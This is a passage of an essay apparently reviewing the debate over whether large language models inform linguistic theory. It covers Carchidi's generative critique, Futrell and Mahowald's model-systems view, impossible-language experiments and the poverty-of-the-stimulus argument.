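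Carchidi objects that they credit LLMs with the structure of language before asking what is distinctive about how people use it. He does not think brain data can make up for this, because data mean little without an adequate theory. He also thinks they underestimate the difficulty of functional competence, because science may be unable to explain the free use of language.

But Mahowald and colleagues were not trying to explain the free use of language. A system could have much of what they call functional competence, reasoning well and knowing a great deal about the world, and still lack freedom in Carchidi's sense because it responds only to prompts. Carchidi himself says they leave open whether LLMs are language users. His objection would count against them only if they claimed that adding more modules would produce a free speaker.

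### Building in the modules

Carchidi guesses that engineers could reproduce parts of creative language use only by abandoning the transformer and deliberately building in modules. His argument is thin. He reasons that transformers lack the creative aspect of language use, so a system that had it would need a fundamentally different design. But even if today's transformers lack it, that does not show which change would supply it, or that modules could not form in training. Training can produce some specialisation that nobody built in. Futrell and Mahowald describe how a model's lower layers tend to deal with the forms of words, and its higher layers with syntax and meaning. The boundaries are fuzzy, though, and these layers are very different from Carchidi's modules.

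Carchidi offers more of an argument about appropriateness. Judging what fits seems to require abduction, and nobody has an efficient general procedure for that. The brain has limited computing power, so it cannot try every possibility. He infers that a machine would need dedicated modules here too, and a radically different architecture. But a problem with no efficient general solution can still have good shortcuts for the cases that arise in practice, and a network could learn them without a dedicated module.

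Carchidi doubts that even all the right modules would be enough, for two reasons. Linguists separated the three properties of creative speech only to study them, and he does not see how computation could direct itself beyond its input. If he is right, no architecture will settle the matter, and the generative account of people has the same gap.

### Neither replacing linguistics nor ignoring LLMs

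Futrell and Mahowald reject both Piantadosi's conclusion and the view that LLMs have nothing to teach linguists. They propose treating LLMs as *model systems*, which researchers study because they are easier to examine than the brain.

Futrell and Mahowald take vision as their precedent. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered brain cells that respond to edges. Decades later, engineers trained neural networks to recognise objects in pictures, and the early layers of these networks developed edge detectors. Daniel Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that later layers corresponded to later stages of visual processing in primates. Futrell and Mahowald explain the match by arguing that a hard task with many constraints has few good solutions, so different systems tend to arrive at similar ones. They expect this to happen with language too.

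Philip Resnik, a commentator on their article, doubts it. He points out that sharks find prey by sensing electricity and dolphins by listening for echoes. In their 2026 response, Futrell and Mahowald say that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could examine. They would, but much of what they learned would be about how sharks differ from dolphins. A model system can help researchers study something without being a theory of it.

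Unlike Piantadosi, they want to keep the concepts of linguistic theory. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens predict human movements from atomic physics alone. The aliens might get every prediction right and still miss the fact that someone wants coffee. Similarly, a complete account of a network's activity would miss something if it left out the idea of a grammatical subject. In their response, they call linguistic theory the best available account of human linguistic competence.

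Some commentators did not believe them. Rawski and Heinz joked that Norm, the generative linguist in the article's opening story, had been invited to dinner and was "on the menu". The suspicion has some basis, because Futrell and Mahowald do take sides. They think the success of LLMs supports theories that derive grammar from patterns of use, and so far does not support generative linguistics. But they would count it as a "striking victory" for generative linguists if LLMs were found to have learned the structures those linguists describe. They also reject the argument that a model trained on strings of words can represent only strings, since people learn language from sounds and come to know more than sounds.

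Portelance and Jasbi go further and claim that LLMs already are generative grammars in Chomsky's original sense. In the 1950s he defined a grammar as a "device" that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and no others. On their account, an untrained network corresponds to Universal Grammar, because its design limits what it can learn, and a trained one corresponds to the grammar of a particular language. If they are right, Piantadosi has refuted much less of Chomsky than he thinks.

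This reconciliation works better for the Chomsky of the 1950s than for Carchidi's biolinguistics, which seeks the laws of a human mental faculty and not just any device with the right output. Portelance and Jasbi recognise this problem and give the example of Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck, which took food and excreted what looked like a digested version of it. An LLM that only matched people's sentences would likewise copy the output of the human faculty without modelling how it works.

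In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt argue that a scientific model need not describe a mechanism, since scientists use many models that leave out causes. Kepler's model of the solar system describes the planets' orbits without any forces, yet it implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, like the Moon, because Venus orbits inside the Earth's path. Such a model captures what they call *modal structure*, which includes what is possible, what is not, and what would happen if things were different. They argue that LLMs capture some of the modal structure of language, even if the models do not reveal how people produce it.

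That is the most defensible sense in which LLMs are models of language, and nothing in Carchidi's argument rules it out. Finding the possibilities in an LLM still takes work, because its probabilities directly show only what is likely. As the example of the snails and crustaceans shows, an impossible sentence can be more probable than a possible one.

### Talking past each other

In 2024 Carchidi allowed LLMs a limited place in linguistics, writing that they may reveal more regularities in how people use language than intuition would suggest. This is in tension with his reliance on Asoulin, who expected theories of language use to find no worthwhile regularities. Carchidi could reply that patterns across millions of sentences do not explain why a person said a particular thing. But those patterns would still give scientists something to study in performance, which he had argued linguists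 should leave aside.

In *What Language Models Don't Do For Us* (June 2026), Carchidi complains that generative and computational linguists are talking past one another as much as they did before LLMs, and partly knowingly. He thinks LLMs have mostly given people new arguments for views they already held. He also criticises his own side, generative linguists, for failing to spell out how far computational models can help a theory of language.

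Carchidi is now close to Futrell and Mahowald on the status of linguistic theory, since none of them wants LLMs to replace it. They still disagree about whether an LLM's internal workings are evidence about a person's. Carchidi asks for an argument that connects the two, and says that reproducing some of what people do with language does not explain how they acquired it. Futrell and Mahowald attempt such an argument with their comparison to vision, which Carchidi's post does not discuss.

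## Do language models show that grammar can be learned from data alone?

Some researchers think LLMs already supply the link from models to children that Carchidi asks for. Contreras Kallens and colleagues argued in 2023 that LLMs are an "existence proof" that a system can learn to produce grammatical sentences just by being exposed to language, "without language-specific computations or representations". They offer this as an answer to the poverty of the stimulus, since a learner can memorise stretches of language, abstract patterns from them and generalise. As Carchidi points out, they limit their claim to grammar and do not say that LLMs understand language or even use it.

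The argument could mean that some system without innate knowledge of language can learn a grammar, or that children are such systems and learn it from what they hear. A working example supports only the first claim. Someone who rows across the Atlantic proves that people can cross it without sails, but not that Columbus did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* calls such arguments "possibility proofs" and adds that anyone who applies them to children must show that LLMs have no other advantage that makes up for the evidence they lack.

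Even the modest claim needs evidence that LLMs have learned a grammar and that nobody built one in.

### Likely sentences and grammatical ones

One of Piantadosi's critics, Roni Katzir, objects that LLMs lack a distinction between likely sentences and grammatical ones. An LLM's probability for a string is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

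A rare word lowers the product of the word probabilities even when the sentence is grammatical, which is why GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to "Snails died the old" than to "The ancient crustaceans expired".

Minimal pairs avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 always gave the correct verb the higher probability after a plural subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". After a singular subject, it did so in 79% of cases. People produce the right verb in such sentences about 85% of the time. Since one verb may be more common than the other, researchers also compare the probability of the same verb after different subjects. "Is" was always more likely after a singular subject than after a plural one, and "are" was more likely after a plural subject in 95% of cases. So the subject's number affected GPT-2's probabilities even in cases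 where the wrong verb had the higher probability.

A model might still pass such tests by using a shortcut. In their 2023 reply to Piantadosi, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz warn that neural networks are notorious for exploiting accidental patterns in test sentences. Futrell and Mahowald concede that a program tracking only short runs of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs, though not as well as a neural model.

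An experiment by Ahuja and colleagues is harder to explain away. They trained networks on English-like text in which the subject was always right next to its verb. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". It therefore fitted both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. When tested on sentences like the second, the networks preferred "is" to "are", as people do. This resembles the problem Chomsky posed with his birds that fly and swim, because the networks had to choose the structural rule without seeing a sentence that required it.

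In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) suggest using LLMs as stand-ins for theories that assume little about language. Researchers can then ask whether such a theory explains how a learner learns a particular pattern from a particular body of text. This is a better question than whether LLMs have "learned language", because the answer may differ from one pattern to the next. For example, Lan and colleagues found that LLMs did not match human learning on "islands", the parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move.

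### Asking a model about grammar

Other researchers ask the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. When Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with three GPT models in 2023, the models' accuracy was barely above chance, and their answers were unstable and biased towards yes. Carchidi cites this as evidence that LLMs master the form of language without the judgement that should come with it.

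Hu and colleagues re-evaluated the models in 2024 and concluded that they matched human judgements on key constructions. They argued that Dentella's team had put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a different task from the one it gave people. Leivada, Dentella and Günther replied that a human-level score does not establish human-like competence unless researchers also test the reasoning behind it. That is true, but a low score does not prove that a model lacks a grammar either. Many fluent speakers would do badly in a grammar quiz, and Futrell and Mahowald observe that a model may answer questions about grammar by a different process from the one it uses to write.

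The reported failures have also gone out of date quickly. In Mendívil-Giró's collection, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy show that in October 2023 ChatGPT did not consistently detect agreement errors and made the same errors itself. They note that newer versions got the test right in July 2025, and refer readers to harder tests by Murphy and colleagues. Murphy and colleagues ran those tests on OpenAI's o3 model and cite them when they write that LLMs "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure". The "glart" question comes from this work. Claude Opus 4.6 added a caveat to its answer, saying that the roles in the sentence could change if the verb worked like Spanish "me gusta" rather than English "I like". This shows more grammatical insight than the question required.

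Current models' fluency and the controlled experiments are strong evidence that LLMs have learned a good deal of grammar. It is much less certain whether they represent it as people do.

### What the network brings to the data

No learner learns from data alone. Countless grammars fit any set of sentences, just as countless curves pass through the same few points, so a learner must tend to prefer some grammars to others. Machine-learning researchers call this preference an *inductive bias*.

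Neural networks have such biases even though nobody wrote rules of grammar into them. Kodner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small dataset that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Apparently, transformers inferred the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, inferred the linear one. The training task matters too. Recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions had learned a rule based on word order. When Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic task, the models learned the hierarchical rule.

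Engineers have also kept the designs that worked and dropped the others. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, compare this to natural selection and argue that neither LLMs nor people are general learners. If they are right, the existence proof leaves out part of an LLM's history, because years of trial and error by engineers may have prepared transformers for language much as evolution may have prepared children for it.

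Kodner and colleagues go further, citing mathematical results on learning that show no method can learn every computable pattern from arbitrary data with feasible time and memory. They infer that a learner with little data must search a restricted range of hypotheses, and they ask what such restrictions could be other than some form of Universal Grammar.

But a preference for hierarchical structure need not be specific to language, as Universal Grammar is supposed to be. Futrell and Mahowald also question how strict the restrictions must be. Very large networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data, yet they often generalise better than more limited ones. They can represent a huge range of hypotheses but favour the simpler ones. Futrell and Mahowald accept that some human biases may be innate, and even specific to language, but LLMs make it less likely that those biases must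 be hard limits on which grammars a learner can consider.

### Impossible languages

If children's biases rule out some grammars, people should be unable to acquire some languages in the normal way. One such language might put a marker exactly three words after each verb, wherever that falls in the sentence. No known human language has rules that count words like this. In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They relied on a 2020 finding by Mitchell and Bowers that recurrent networks easily learned agreement in partly reversed sentences.

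Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim in 2024. They trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, most of them made by shuffling or reversing words. Throughout training, *perplexity*, roughly how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, stayed lower for English than for the altered versions. Such experiments are useful because researchers could not ethically raise a child on shuffled English and, as team member Isabel Papadimitriou told Quanta Magazine (2025), "There's no animal model of language."

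Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They say that only two of the languages were much harder than English. One shuffled words at random, so it had no order to learn. The other used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many orders. GPT-2 learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder. These descriptions can both be true, because the languages GPT-2 learned almost as easily were still slightly harder than English.

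Later experiments have not settled the matter. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than impossible variants of that language. But when they compared across languages, its performance did not separate the real ones from the impossible ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and on six altered versions of each. It learned the real language better in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what would be expected by chance.

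Some of their alterations are weak tests, though. One swaps only the first and third words of a sentence. Another reverses the whole sentence, which keeps its phrases together but breaks other general patterns, such as those governing pronouns. The real language scored better with GPT-2 in only two of nine cases for each of these. Without them, it scored better in 24 of the remaining 36 comparisons, which improves on the overall result but could still be chance. Ziv, Lan and Chemla also acknowledge that their training settings differed from those of Kallini and colleagues and might have affected the results, though they think a sound measure should not be so sensitive to them.

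*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), however, suggests that language models learn real language better than altered versions of it. A small GPT-2 ended training with a prediction error of 0.83 on natural language, compared with 1.63 on language with an artificial negation rule and 1.81 on reversed sentences. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the study cannot show how much the gap would vary between runs.

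The two sides also disagree about what would count as success. Bowers and Mitchell hold that a model that easily learns even some impossible languages is not an adequate model of human learning. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) want to use both successes and failures to find out which biases help with language. One candidate is a preference for keeping words that predict each other close together. They propose weakening a model's nearly perfect memory for earlier words to see whether it behaves more like a person. They also take up new test languages from Tim Hunter, who objects that the 2024 study did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, which is the contrast that matters most for Chomsky's argument.

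Carchidi's position in 2024 was more careful than Chomsky's. He allowed that LLMs might not learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility", but thought their ability to learn impossible ones at all counted against them, since people can only treat such a language as a puzzle. However, Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian. Generative linguists reply that the brain handled the two differently. If so, the question is whether an LLM also handles them differently, and we can't tell that from learning curves alone.

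If LLMs with no built-in grammar reliably failed to learn impossible languages, linguists would have less reason to propose an innate grammar to explain why such languages do not exist. If LLMs learn them easily, that argument against innateness fails, but this does not show that children have an innate grammar.

### How much a child hears

Children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, according to Kodner and colleagues. Most know fewer than a thousand words around age three, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the people around them. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which a child would need 30,000 years to hear. The gap has since grown. *A promise of LLMs*, a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, puts the input at 30 trillion words for LLMs and roughly 100 million for a person. It argues that this difference changes the learning problem so much that researchers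 should not assume the two kinds of learner will reach similar solutions.

Piantadosi expected training on small datasets to improve. Kodner and colleagues doubted it would, because the field had made progress by using ever more data. Researchers have since built a programme around small models called BabyLMs, which they train on 10 to 100 million words. Salhan (2025), in *Linguistics in the Age of Language Models*, calls these amounts "naturalistic quantities" and sees the models as a way to simulate what theories of acquisition predict.

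One early example, BabyBERTa, learned from transcripts of speech to children. Its developers and others reported good results on grammar tests for models trained on data closer to what a child hears. In a chapter in Mendívil-Giró's collection, Kodner, Vázquez Martínez and others check such claims by comparing BabyBERTa with programs that see only five words at a time and with simple rules about word order. This is the right control, because if a program limited to five words does as well as the network on a test, that test cannot show that the network has learned hierarchical grammar from the amount of language a child hears.

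Deliberately adding biases has not yet closed the gap either. In 2025, McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network human-like expectations before training it, but Bowers argues that this barely improved how efficiently it learned from data.

Even if a model and a child received the same number of words, the comparison would not be fair. Text comes with spaces between words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. But the child can also see what people are talking about and get things by asking for them. A small model that learned grammar from text alone would still be striking evidence that children need less innate help than Chomsky supposed. At present, LLMs provide much stronger evidence about what a machine can learn than about how a child learns.

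### From the model to the child

Carchidi adds little of his own on acquisition. In 2024 he mostly relied on other people's poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, including those of Kodner and colleagues. He also cited Gabe Dupre, who argues that computational models oversimplify learning. What a child hears reflects the speaker's grammar, but also memory, aims and the mechanics of speech. Even if a machine can recover a grammar from sentences which that grammar generated, it doesn't follow that a child can recover one from what they hear. This is a good argument against experiments with artificial languages, but a weaker one against LLMs, because people wrote their training text for all sorts of reasons and left their mistakes in it.

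By June 2026 Carchidi was asking for an argument that links models to children, and he also had a more direct objection. In a note, he summarises a forthcoming paper which argues that existence proofs depend on the false assumption that LLMs "learn" language from data in a way comparable to an infant's learning. He thinks a child's ability to acquire language remains "something of a mystery".

This is a good reply to anyone who draws conclusions about children directly from LLMs. It does not refute the modest claim that some process, whatever we call it, can get grammar out of text. That claim still matters because poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments often assume that no general learner could get a certain rule from certain data. If a network gets the rule from comparable data, linguists need another reason to call the rule innate.

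### Learning not to be an automaton

Carchidi also takes from Mark Baker a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument about the creative use of language. Baker wrote in 2007 that a child acquiring this ability from experience would first have to learn that its parents are not automata, because they speak freely, without limit and appropriately. The child would then have to learn that it can speak like this too, and finally "how not to be an automaton". Nobody can specify this last step, and Baker thinks a child could not learn even the first.

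But children can talk without holding any view about automata. A learner also doesn't need someone to specify what it learns. Chatbots have learned to write tactful replies, though nobody could write down everything that makes a reply tactful. Carchidi can answer that a tactful chatbot is still an automaton. That would save the claim about freedom, but the argument would then have little to do with how much speech a child hears, since no amount would be enough.

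Baker tentatively concludes that the creative use of language is a separate module of the mind, though not one located in a particular part of the brain. He also tentatively concludes that no computational description can capture it, based on his argument about abduction, which draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He adds that we judge whether a remark is appropriate entirely by its meaning, not its syntax, and he thought this would explain why no program had reproduced creative language use. Chatbots now give appropriate replies, which weakens that explanation but does not show that people judge appropriateness by computation.
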